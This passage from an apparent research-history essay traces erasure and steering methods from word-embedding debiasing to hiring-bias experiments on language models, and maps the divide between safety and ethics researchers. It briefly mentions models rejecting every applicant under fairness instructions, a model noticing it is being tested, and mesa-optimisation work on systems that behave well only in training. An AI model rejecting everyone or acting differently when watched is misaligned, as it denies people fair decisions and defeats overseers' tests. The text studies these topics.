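The perfect score in the last row is meaningless because the model rejected everyone. Projecting out 500 random dimensions had the same effect on both tasks. As with Gemma-3, setting dimensions to a typical value is usually safer than setting them to zero, especially when an edit covers so many. Instructions also failed. Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring to 20.34, and several stronger wordings made it reject everyone.

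Nguyen and Tan then applied a subspace they had found with admissions prompts to hiring decisions. Averaging the subspace reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, which they count as a success. But projecting out a random subspace reduced it to 3.95, so much of the gain may have had little to do with race. When they merely reformatted the application as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate by 37 points. When the application stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the subspace worked no better than averaging the whole hidden state. Results for LLaMA were even weaker.

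It is not clear why one study found such good transfer and the other so little. Karvonen and Marks used much larger models, which may represent race more consistently. They also edited every layer, so information removed at one layer could not easily reappear at a later one. The choice of direction may matter too. A search that rewards any change in the decision can pick up features peculiar to one prompt, whereas a difference between averages is harder to overfit. That would be consistent with the 2022 results on mean projection. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

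### Steering on bias benchmarks

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used steering vectors against social bias more generally. In *Shifting Perspectives*, they made vectors for eight kinds of bias, including age, disability and religion, and added them to the hidden states of Mistral 7B. For each vector, they took 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the answer was stereotyped, and extracted the first principal component of the differences. They acknowledge that the 2016 debiasing paper is similar in concept.

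They trained the vectors on part of BBQ, a set of questions such as which of two people forgot a meeting, where the correct answer is often that nobody can tell. They also tested the vectors on two other bias benchmarks and on MMLU. The table gives the average change, in points, from the unedited model. Self-Debias prompts the model to check its own answers for bias.

| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
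|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be fair | +8.9 | +5.2 | −3.2 | −16.3 |
| Self-Debias | +3.3 | +1.6 | – | −9.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.2 | +2.2 | +8.8 | −23.4 |
| Steering | +12.8 | +8.3 | +1.1 | −3.9 |

Steering did best on two of the three bias benchmarks and did the least damage to general knowledge. But fine-tuning left the model with an MMLU score of 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a more careful fine-tune would probably have compared better with steering. The gain on BBQ may also come partly from the model answering "can't tell" more often. That would be an improvement on ambiguous questions, but of little use to an employer who has to choose someone.

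Projection also suits hiring better than adding a fixed vector, which pushes every candidate in the same direction. For this reason, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, subtract each hidden state's own component along a gender direction at a single layer. In eight models, they measured how strongly a sentence tilted the model towards predicting one gender. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in the best case, Mistral-Nemo 12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 7B.

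When Cyberey and colleagues moved to a new task, filling in missing pronouns, the smallest model's hidden states fell mostly on the female side of zero, and the edit undercorrected sentences with a male bias. They fixed this by first subtracting the average hidden state for the new task. This suggests that a midpoint may also need updating when the prompts change, although Karvonen and Marks got good results without updating theirs.

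### Old worries about erasure

Karvonen and Marks use the same core operation as the 2016 debiasing paper, which they cite along with iterative nullspace projection and LEACE. Their additions to the 2016 and 2020 methods are the shift to a midpoint, the edit at every layer of a running model, and a test on that model's own hiring decisions.

Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to erase them from the model, so they did not test for linear guardedness or nonlinear traces. Researchers on erasure still run such tests. For example, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains new classifiers on edited vectors to measure how much of the attribute remains. For hiring, leftover traces matter only if the model uses them, and the small gaps suggest that it mostly did not use them in these scenarios. The traces might matter more in a new scenario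 or after further training.

Proxies for race and gender are a more serious concern. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for a user's expertise by contrasting sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from beginners. Steering against it cut Llama-3 8B's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2% on a version of Karvonen and Marks's task. They report that stating a user's race, gender or income could shift the model's position along this direction even when the reading level of its answers barely changed. The evidence for race and gender is mixed, since they also report no significant differences for either in a caption to their main results. But if race does alter a model's estimate of competence, an edit must remove race before the estimate forms, because removing it afterwards would leave the altered estimate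 in place. Editing every layer should help, though Karvonen and Marks did not check this.

An edit for one bias can also worsen another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that methods targeting racial bias lowered a combined score for language quality and freedom from stereotypes by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 points on professions, which they did not target. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White men and women, and did not measure effects on age or disability bias. Cyberey and colleagues add that a model can look fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair to people with a particular combination, such as Black women.

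Equal treatment of paired résumés is also only one meaning of fairness. The 2019 biographies included each person's real occupation, so researchers could compare how often a classifier correctly identified female and male surgeons. The résumés allow no such comparison, because nobody knows which candidates deserved an interview. A model could give the same answer whenever only the name changes and still reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, for example by penalising career breaks, which are more common among mothers.

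## How separate the two communities are

By 2025 at least some people, such as Karvonen and Marks, were using both literatures, but one paper cannot show how far apart the two fields are in general. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance by looking at who writes papers with whom.

### Co-authors at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover AI or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. A first filter kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. "Debiasing" and "gender bias" are on the ethics list, and "interpretability" is on the safety list. Many of the matching papers were irrelevant, so a language model then screened the titles and abstracts and kept the 6,442 papers it classified as mainly about safety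 or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise (9.5% of papers). They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with two or more papers and linked every pair who had written a paper together.

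Homophily, the share of these co-authorship links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. Homophily would have been about half if two groups of this size had chosen co-authors at random, so the split looks large.

However, 51% of these authors were mixed, and the three percentages leave no room for a separate mixed group. If 73.5% of safety's links are within safety and 68.2% of ethics' links are within ethics, then for every link between the two sides there are about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That makes 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, which matches the overall figure of 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left the mixed authors out. Homophily would then be 100%, because a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and so can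 never have written one with a pure ethics author. Presumably they assigned each mixed author to one side, in which case the 83.1% reflects which way people lean. But they describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, which is a much stronger claim.

Some of the homophily is also automatic, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. When two people write a paper on reward hacking, the paper links them and gives both a safety keyword. The significance test shuffled the labels among authors, which removes this connection from the comparison network but leaves it in the real one. Measuring homophily between another pair of neighbouring fields would help show whether this separation is unusual, since translation researchers presumably also write mostly with each other.

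Roytburg and Miller also counted steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, two people who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. The table shows how often a random pair was connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

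Only 16.9% of ethics–safety author pairs were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the group labels were shuffled. Pairs of ethics authors were connected even less often, so the low figure partly reflects loose connections among ethics researchers rather than a barrier between the fields. By seven steps, cross-group pairs were only 1 percentage point behind the average for pairs within a group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

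The shuffled figure of 21.5% may also be too high a baseline. Averaging the three five-step rates, weighted by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors, gives about 18.6%. The shuffled figure probably includes mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more links.

The paper's other main finding is that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. These authors connect people throughout the network, and only about 5 percentage points of the concentration are specific to safety and ethics.

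Roytburg and Miller also write that the connections collapse far faster than in their comparison networks when the best-connected authors are removed, but their figures don't support this. Removing 200 authors cut the share of paths through the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%. With shuffled labels, the share fell slightly further, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

The study finds a divide, but a milder one than its abstract suggests. It also misses much of what matters for the history of erasure, because its data start in 2020, four years after hard debiasing, and leave out preprints and forums. A map of conference co-authors could not show, for example, that Li and colleagues took the idea of a second probe from a forum post that referred readers to iterative nullspace projection. People can also read a paper without knowing anyone who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this and call their result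 a measure of social and institutional separation. In their data, papers are less divided than researchers, with a homophily of 71.2% when they linked papers that shared authors.

### Who cited whom

The references of the main works in this history are a more direct test, though a small one.

| Work | Earlier erasure work it cites | Author who links the two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing, 2016 | Schmidt's 2015 blog post | James Zou, who co-wrote a steering paper in 2023 |
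| Iterative nullspace projection, 2020 | Hard debiasing | Ravfogel, who later co-wrote *LEACE* |
| *LEACE*, 2023 | Hard debiasing, iterative nullspace projection | Ravfogel and Cotterell, writing with EleutherAI |
| Activation addition, 2023 | None | None known |
| "Quirky" models, 2023 | *LEACE* | Belrose, first author of *LEACE* |
| Hiring models, 2025 | Hard debiasing, iterative nullspace projection, *LEACE* | None known |
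| Nadaf's fine-tuning study, 2026 | Iterative nullspace projection, *LEACE* | None known |

Every work in the table cites earlier work on erasure except one, which is also the only one that adds a vector instead of removing something. The two other steering papers from 2023 fit the same pattern, since only *Representation Engineering*, which includes projection among its tools, cites work on erasure. With so few papers, this could be chance. But if alignment researchers had simply been cut off from fairness research, those who projected out directions would probably have missed the earlier work too.

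The links between authors are more fragile. Ravfogel and Belrose account for much of the last column, and without their collaboration on *LEACE*, the safety studies that used it would have needed another erasure method. But the hiring study and Nadaf's study cite the older methods, although neither has a known author from that line of work. By then, a reader could find the older methods through the references in *LEACE*.

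### What alignment researchers knew about bias research

Alignment researchers knew of fairness research well before they used its methods. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed fairness among the concerns that AI raises and wrote that they "strongly support" work on it. The paper itself focuses on accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from a badly chosen goal, careless training or similar mistakes.

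A sexist word embedding arguably fits that definition. Nobody intended "nurse" to be closer to "she" than to "he"; the association came from the training text, and it can do harm. But Amodei and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that act on their own. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. They thought systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential for harm. Much fairness research is about recommendations, for example on whom to interview or release on parole, so this judgement put most of it outside the agenda.

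The agenda's omission of word vectors is weak evidence that safety researchers overlooked debiasing, because the agenda appeared in the same month as the debiasing team's own workshop paper. Timing is a less likely explanation for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which revises the list of problems "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". Both hard debiasing and iterative nullspace projection were public by then, but the paper's section on related research agendas mentions fairness only once, in a list with policy, privacy and ethics.

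Each community was cool toward the other. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, an interview about the 2016 agenda, Conn (2016) began by recalling that summer's four White House symposia on AI. Conn had watched all of them and noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest that began in April 2018, gives a better idea of what alignment researchers were reading. Issue #23 (Shah, 2018) has a heading for fairness and bias under "near-term concerns". The entry describes a Google competition that asked people to train an image classifier on photographs mostly from North America and Europe, then tested it on photographs from elsewhere. Shah was "really interested in the techniques" because the test data differed so sharply from the training data, and hoped that some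 entries would contain solutions that could work in other settings.

This is a clear example of an alignment researcher looking through bias research for tools. Shah was looking for help with distributional shift (a difference between training and use), which was already one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda. Word-vector debiasing, the technique alignment researchers would later want from fairness research, was two years old by September 2018, but it did not obviously match any problem on that list. A single issue of the newsletter cannot show whether it ever covered debiasing.

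### Brian Christian's interviews

Brian Christian, a writer on computer science, asked researchers directly whether AI safety and research on fairness, accountability and transparency belonged together. He began working full-time on a book about machine learning and human values in 2016, published in 2020 as *The Alignment Problem*. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he describes starting with a hunch that the two fields were "really part of the same project". Both try to make machine-learning systems do what people want, whether the system is a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion.

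About half of the people Christian spoke to agreed, including Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 agenda. Christian remembers Amodei saying early on that the problems were closely related "even at a technical level", and that people underappreciated this. Christian is recalling conversations with people he chose, so "about half" is not a survey result. His account does show that some prominent safety researchers thought about the connection years before 2023, and that quite a few people rejected it after considering it.

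*The Alignment Problem* also describes the debiasing work. According to an online summary of the book, Christian recounts how Tolga Bolukbasi and Adam Kalai, two members of the 2016 team, subtracted "man" from "doctor", added "woman" and got "nurse". Nissim and colleagues had questioned the reliability of such analogies in 2019.

Christian's *The Alignment Problem* explains both the bias in word embeddings and how to remove it. In a 2021 review, the Bayesian Investor Blog's reviewer wrote that the book gave enough technical detail to "mostly figure out" how to implement the fix, at least in a simple system. The reviewer was worried about AIs powerful enough to subjugate humanity and had been sceptical of the book's focus on present-day problems, but came away respecting it.

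The same review raises two objections to the method. First, it removes the distinction between "grandfathered in" and "grandmothered in", which the reviewer saw as choosing a viewpoint rather than reaching a neutral one. Second, somebody has to decide which words should lose their gender. One of the book's examples is "rabbi", where the answer depends on the denomination (Orthodox or Reform, for instance).

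The reviewer then remarks that this system only learned the meanings of words, and that in a system with other goals the relevant knowledge would probably be spread out in ways that are harder to find. So in April 2021 at least one reader concerned with AI risk understood the method, considered how it might extend to other systems, and doubted that extending it would be easy. Ravfogel and colleagues had already edited BERT's hidden states by then, but a reader who knew only the word-vector version had no particular reason to expect that.

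A forum review, *[Book Review] "The Alignment Problem" by Brian Christian*, suggests a similar reception among sceptical readers. The reviewer combed the text for errors and "reluctantly" concluded that the book was fantastic. From late 2020, an account of debiasing was available in a popular book with "alignment" in its title. This makes ignorance a less convincing explanation for the delay after that point, although many researchers will not have read the book, and reading about a method is very different from trying it.

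### Distraction and vagueness

If people in each community knew of the other, they may have had reasons to avoid it. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes open hostility between researchers concerned with present-day AI and those concerned with long-term risks. Some in the first group regarded long-term worries as overblown and a distraction from real problems. Some in the second thought the risks from advanced AI were far greater than any from current systems.

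Roytburg and Miller call the complaint against safety research the distraction argument. Talent, money and attention are limited, and critics say safety researchers devote them to unlikely catastrophes while existing systems harm people, disproportionately those from marginalised groups. They argue that justice for these people keeps getting postponed until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk.

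Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the explainer *Isn't the real concern with AI that it's biased?*, replies with an analogy, asking whether we should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. The explainer adds that society can deal with both kinds of problem, and that some research, including interpretability, helps with both. The analogy is a good reply to the claim that future risks don't matter because present harms exist, but not to the complaint about resources, since money spent on sea walls can't be spent on irrigation. The point about shared research is the better reply, and erasure is a good example. Fairness researchers had already developed early versions of the method, so safety researchers could use them without taking anything away from work on discrimination.

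The complaint in the other direction is that ethics research is hard to turn into engineering, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. A call for justice or inclusivity may be right without specifying what an engineer should change in a model. The difficulty also arises because many ethics researchers see harm as the product of a whole social system, including who builds the software and who gets to object. Changing only the model may leave most of that system as it was.

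Debiasing is a strong counterexample to the general form of this complaint. Bolukbasi and colleagues turned a concern about stereotypes into a one-line formula, and Ravfogel and colleagues turned it into a procedure with public code. But the complaint still partly applies. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to choose by hand which words should keep their gender, and no formula could have made that choice for them, as the case of "rabbi" shows. The formula was also the part of the work that alignment researchers could reuse.

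Both arguments are about which problems deserve effort, and someone could accept either in full and still use the other side's mathematics to project out a direction. The arguments might matter indirectly, if people who think a field is misguided stop reading its papers. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (June 2020), in its summary of Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, calls the divide artificial and says that each group takes a reductionist view of the other's work, which makes relevant work harder to spot. A method could plausibly go unnoticed this way, but the summary gives no example of one that did.

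### Doubts about the divide

Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers overstate the split between near-term and long-term work. They replace it with four questions: whether the research is about current systems or much more advanced ones, whether it is about immediate or distant effects on society, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each answer is a matter of degree, and one answer doesn't determine the others. For instance, unfair decisions by today's simple algorithms might lead to inequality that lasts for generations.

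Prunkl and Whittlestone also give an example of how belonging to a camp can lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

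Some people have worked in both communities. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues presented *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023), a paper on biased predictions, at a Stanford conference on existential risks. Fazl Barez, who co-wrote it, was later first author of the 2026 survey on model internals.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the broadest case against the divide. They object to defining AI safety by its concern with human extinction, partly because this may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons. To find out what safety researchers work on, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 candidate papers and kept 383.

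Most of the papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found were about ordinary technical problems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and others covered attacks on models, safe exploration by learning agents, and ways to monitor systems. The two researchers conclude that dividing the field into near-term problems and long-term existential ones "may oversimplify" it, since the same vocabulary and technical difficulties appear in both.

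The review is good evidence that much AI safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence that safety and fairness researchers work together, because the search was not designed to find fairness research. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and its stated motivation had to include a clear need for safe AI. A paper on debiasing word vectors could easily fail both conditions. The review also only partly covers preprints and leaves out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where, according to the review, some communities hold their central discussions. It therefore under-represents the people most likely to think of safety in terms of extinction.

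The two large counts do not really contradict each other. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by whether their papers used safety or ethics vocabulary, and found that people who use the same vocabulary tend to write together. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked only at papers that used safety vocabulary, and found many practical concerns in them. Neither study examined whether the two groups use the same techniques, which matters more for the history of erasure.

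The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offers a small clue to how separate the two communities were. For each kind of risk, they list two influential papers with concrete methods, chosen by citation count. One of the two for monitoring is about concept activation vectors, which represent human concepts as directions in the hidden states of an image-recognition network. They counted this widely cited method as safety research, so people in the field could come across the idea of a concept as a direction without reading about gender and word embeddings.

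## Was the delay due to attention or to technical limits?

By 2021 at least some people worried about AI risk had read about debiasing, and most of those who later removed directions cited the earlier work. That doesn't explain why they started so late. One answer is that alignment researchers were not paying attention:

1. The method was public and cheap.
2. Suitable models existed well before 2023.
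3. Safety researchers would have learned something by trying the method on them.
4. They did not try it because they were looking elsewhere.

The technical explanation is that projection had little to offer AI safety until models and methods improved. Each of the four claims is true of some years between 2016 and 2023, but it is hard to find a year when all four were clearly true.

### Public and cheap

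In 2016 anyone with a laptop could project out a gender direction. The calculation needed ten pairs of words, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had put their code online. Ravfogel and colleagues released code for their method, nullspace projection, in 2020. By February 2023, *FairPy* (2023), a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in language models, included a ready-made version of nullspace projection for models that generate text.

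That version came from Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, who had edited GPT-2 as it wrote. GPT-2 scores every word w in its vocabulary by the inner product of the word's vector e(w) with the last hidden state f. Liang and colleagues replaced this score with

e(w)·Pf,

where P is a projection matrix that they had trained, by the 2020 method, to hide gender or religion. They then mixed the edited probabilities with the original ones, and gave the edited ones more weight when the likely next words had a strong link to a gender or religion.

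To test the edit, they had GPT-2 continue sentences about men and women, and a classifier rated how favourably each text described the person. On one set of prompts, the gap between men and women in negative ratings fell from 0.160 to 0.003. On prompts about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034. Human raters noticed less change, at least in texts about religious groups, whose average fairness rating rose from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5. They also tried projecting out a subspace computed from word pairs, as in 2016, which made the text fairer still and changed its quality little.

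By mid-2021, fairness researchers were removing directions from a language model as it ran. They published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which is not a specialist fairness venue, and released their code. Nothing technical stopped an alignment researcher from repeating the experiment with a different concept, so this work is the best evidence in this history that the delay was due to inattention.

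The method did have weaknesses. Applying the projection at full strength to every word lowered GPT-2's language score on a stereotype benchmark from 88.46 to 82.83, though mixing in the original probabilities avoided the loss. The classifiers behind the projection were a bigger problem. A classifier trained on simple template sentences scored 91.4% on similar sentences but 53.6% on sentences from real text, and more varied training data raised its score on real text only to 63.7%. A projection is unlikely to remove a concept that its classifier mostly fails to detect. This matters even more for safety, because the worrying cases are often unfamiliar.

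### Four-year-old models

Some of the 2023 experiments used models that had been public for years. Turner and colleagues demonstrated activation addition on GPT-2-XL. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction for positive and negative sentiment in the smallest version of GPT-2. The table compares these with other experiments, using calendar years.

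| Experiment | Year | Model | Model's year | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection on biographies | 2020 | BERT | 2018 | 2 |
| Liang and colleagues, less biased text | 2021 | GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 |
| Turner and colleagues, love and weddings | 2023 | GPT-2-XL | 2019 | 4 |
| Tigges and colleagues, sentiment | 2023 | GPT-2 small | 2019 | 4 |
| *LEACE*, parts of speech at one layer | 2023 | BERT | 2018 | 5 |
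| *LEACE*, parts of speech at every layer | 2023 | LLaMA, Pythia | 2023 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, truthfulness | 2023 | LLaMA | 2023 | 0 |
| Rimsky and colleagues, chat behaviour | 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | 2023 | 0 |
| Anthropic, awareness of being tested | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 0 |

Researchers used the old models in experiments on love, sentiment and grammar, and the new ones mostly in experiments on truthfulness and the behaviour of assistants. A lack of suitable models therefore cannot explain why nobody in alignment added a love vector to GPT-2 in 2020, but it might well explain why nobody steered a chat assistant.

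Hardware limits can't explain the delay either. Turner and colleagues report using a single workstation with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and cards with that much memory were already on sale in 2019. The work was also quick. They found most of their example prompt pairs in minutes, and the first author got several striking results in the first hour of using the technique.

But an easy experiment can still be hard to think of. Turner and colleagues write that they were surprised theirs worked, because nobody had trained the model to handle hidden states from one text added to those of another. Someone who expected gibberish in 2019 would have had no reason to try it, even if it took only an hour.

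### Smile vectors, a sentiment neuron and plug-and-play models

There were hints that it might work. In 2016 Tom White described a "smile vector" for generated faces, the average for smiling faces minus the average for the others. Women in the training photographs smiled more often than men, so adding the vector also made a face less masculine. White had to balance the photographs to separate smiling from gender.

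In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether a review was positive. By fixing that neuron's value, they could make the network write praise or complaints. Plug-and-play language models, first published in December 2019, use a separate classifier for a topic or sentiment to find the direction in which to push GPT-2's internal states. Turner and colleagues call this method an early antecedent of their own, activation addition. The earlier method computes new gradients as the text is written, so it is much slower than adding a fixed vector, but its model and aim are nearly the same as in activation addition.

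These precedents are evidence against blaming the delay on the divide between fairness and alignment. Researchers do mostly co-author papers within their own field, but none of these three methods came from fairness research, and the sentiment neuron came from a company where Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was then working on safety. If the divide had been the main obstacle, alignment researchers should have taken up steering years before erasure, but they took up both in 2023. The obstacle seems to have applied to editing hidden states in general, wherever the idea came from.

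### What technical limits can explain

The delay is easiest to excuse before 2018, because a word embedding has no behaviour to correct. A safety researcher could have removed a direction from an embedding and measured which word vectors changed, but not whether any system had become safer. Bolukbasi and colleagues still had a reason to edit the vectors, because search engines and other software already used them.

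GPT-2 lacks the behaviours that alignment researchers later wanted to control. It continues whatever text it receives. It does not routinely refuse harmful requests, so researchers would have had no refusal to remove, and it does not write that a scenario looks like a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. There was hardly any delay in controlling behaviours like these. Meta released Llama 2 Chat in July 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues were steering it before the end of the year.

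Another difficulty was that, from 2020, the most capable language models, starting with GPT-3, were mostly available only through their owners' servers. Turner and colleagues point out that activation addition needs a model's hidden states, which such services generally do not provide. This limit was only partial, because staff at the large laboratories could examine the internals of their own models, and EleutherAI released the weights of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J in 2021. Turner and colleagues later repeated their experiments on GPT-J.

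The claim that erasure at every layer was impossible before *LEACE* is true of iterative nullspace projection, which deletes too many directions per layer. But removing a small number of random directions at every layer did not make LLaMA 7B worse at predicting text, so removing a single direction at every layer was feasible as soon as transformers existed.

Researchers lacked a reason to think that removing one direction would be enough, and the best-known results from 2019 to 2022 were evidence against it. Gonen and Goldberg had shown how much gender information survived hard debiasing, and Ravfogel and colleagues wrote of "dozens to hundreds" of gender directions. A careful reader of the fairness literature in 2021 could have concluded that erasing a concept properly would ruin the hidden state. Mean projection corrected this impression in late 2022, and the *LEACE* theorem settled the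 question for linear classifiers in 2023. On erasure, closer attention to the earlier work might therefore have discouraged alignment researchers as much as it helped them.

A shortage of labelled data is the weakest of the technical explanations. Erasure does need many labelled words. *LEACE* used a program called spaCy to generate part-of-speech tags for its scrubbing texts, which had none, and no comparable program exists for deception. But Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and one of their methods split the hidden states into two clusters and took the difference between the centres, without using the labels.

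### What alignment researchers were doing from 2016 to 2019

AI safety was a young and small field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research from 2015 and identified value alignment, or getting AI systems to act on human values, as the most important long-term topic. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, also found that serious publishing on value alignment began around 2015. Most of the papers it reviewed propose either a technique or a way of thinking about the problem.

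Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* shows in more detail what this work was about. Shah chose from roughly 500 articles and linked to more than 300. They are mainly about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal, and about people's ability to supervise them:

- In value learning, a system infers what people want from what they do. The difficulty is telling a person's values apart from their mistakes.
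- In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors even when both know more than the judge.
- Work on mesa-optimisation asks whether training could produce a system with a goal of its own, which behaves well in training and badly elsewhere.
- Impact measures penalise an agent for side effects, or for gaining power it does not need.

The review also covers decision theory, forecasting, and a long argument about how suddenly AI would improve. Shah says it barely touches interpretability because he had not been following the subject. The review reflects what one person read, and it leaves out people like Chris Olah, second author of the 2016 agenda, who spent these years studying image-recognition networks. Still, Shah's job was to summarise the field, and he could write a review this long without including the study of hidden states.

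Ignoring word embeddings was reasonable given these aims. Safety researchers feared an agent with the wrong goal, and an embedding has no goals. In 2017 it was also not obvious that language models would lead to powerful AI. Many researchers expected it to come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so it made sense to study the reward.

Ignoring what the debiasing researchers learned about tests is harder to defend. In 2019, while alignment researchers were writing about systems that only look aligned during training, Gonen and Goldberg published a concrete case of a fix that scored well on its own measure of bias but left much of the bias in place. The analogy is loose, since word vectors do not try to deceive. But anyone could have reproduced the result in an afternoon, and it would have taught the useful habit of training a new classifier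 after any edit to check what remains. The claim that safety researchers would have learned something holds up well here, even for the years when there was no behaviour to steer.

The interest in agents kept researchers away from hidden states only for a time. Before they turned to GPT-2-XL, Turner and several co-authors had worked on a small network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. When they subtracted a "cheese vector" from the network's hidden states, the mouse ignored the cheese. Their field's traditional concern with agents led them to activation addition once they started to look inside the agent.

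### Three separate delays

The seven years between 2016 and 2023 combine delays with different causes, and only one of them is really about alignment researchers.

Researchers in language processing evidently saw quickly that projection was a general operation. Its first use outside fairness came at most four years after hard debiasing, and arguably before it, since Schmidt had projected out gender in 2015 to study how students write. Ravfogel and colleagues mention a closely related 2017 method for privacy, which removes the directions a classifier doesn't use for its task, along with any private information they carry. The 2018 method that Jorgensen and colleagues built on used projection simply to improve an embedding, and amnesic probing applied nullspace projection to grammar in 2020.

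The earliest clear use of nullspace projection on an alignment question in this history is Roger's forum post of March 2023, about three years after the method was published. Roger was examining a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had published only about three months earlier, in December 2022. So once alignment researchers had a question about directions, one of them was soon projecting directions out, and knew of the 2020 paper. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment researchers were unaware of nullspace projection. It is more likely that few of them had a use for it before the work of Burns and colleagues.

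The remaining interval, from use to citation, was usually zero for erasure, as with Roger, *LEACE* and the study of "quirky" models. For steering it was about two years, from activation addition in 2023 to a 2025 benchmark that listed the debiasing paper among steering's precursors. A missing citation denies the earlier researchers some credit but doesn't necessarily slow later research.

### An experiment for 2019

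Suppose an alignment researcher had read the debiasing paper in 2019 and wanted to try it on a model that writes. A reasonable plan would have been:

1. Put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into the sentence "I thought this movie was …" and record GPT-2's hidden states at the adjective.
2. Subtract the negative average from the positive one at each layer, and scale the result to length one.
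3. Project this direction out at every layer, and see whether GPT-2 still continues a glowing review with "great" and a hostile one with "terrible". Repeat with a random direction.
4. Train a new classifier on the edited hidden states, to check whether sentiment is really gone.
5. Go back to the unedited model and add or subtract the direction while it writes.

Everything on this list was available. OpenAI had released the smaller versions of GPT-2 by the summer, though it didn't release GPT-2-XL until November. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a 2013 collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, could have provided a test on real text.

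Tigges and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2023, which suggests how this one might have gone. In GPT-2 small, the weights of a trained classifier pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between averages, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. As the team subtracted more of a sentiment direction, the model's continuations of a positive review became steadily more negative but stayed fairly coherent.

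They also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers by replacing one text's component along it with that of a text of opposite sentiment. In Pythia 1.4B, a larger model, doing this with the difference between averages reversed the answer for 81.8% of template sentences. On real film reviews it reversed only 17.4%, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 53.5% for a direction trained specifically to change the model's output. Removing the sentiment direction entirely eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on real reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas alone, where the model had apparently collected the sentiment of the preceding words.

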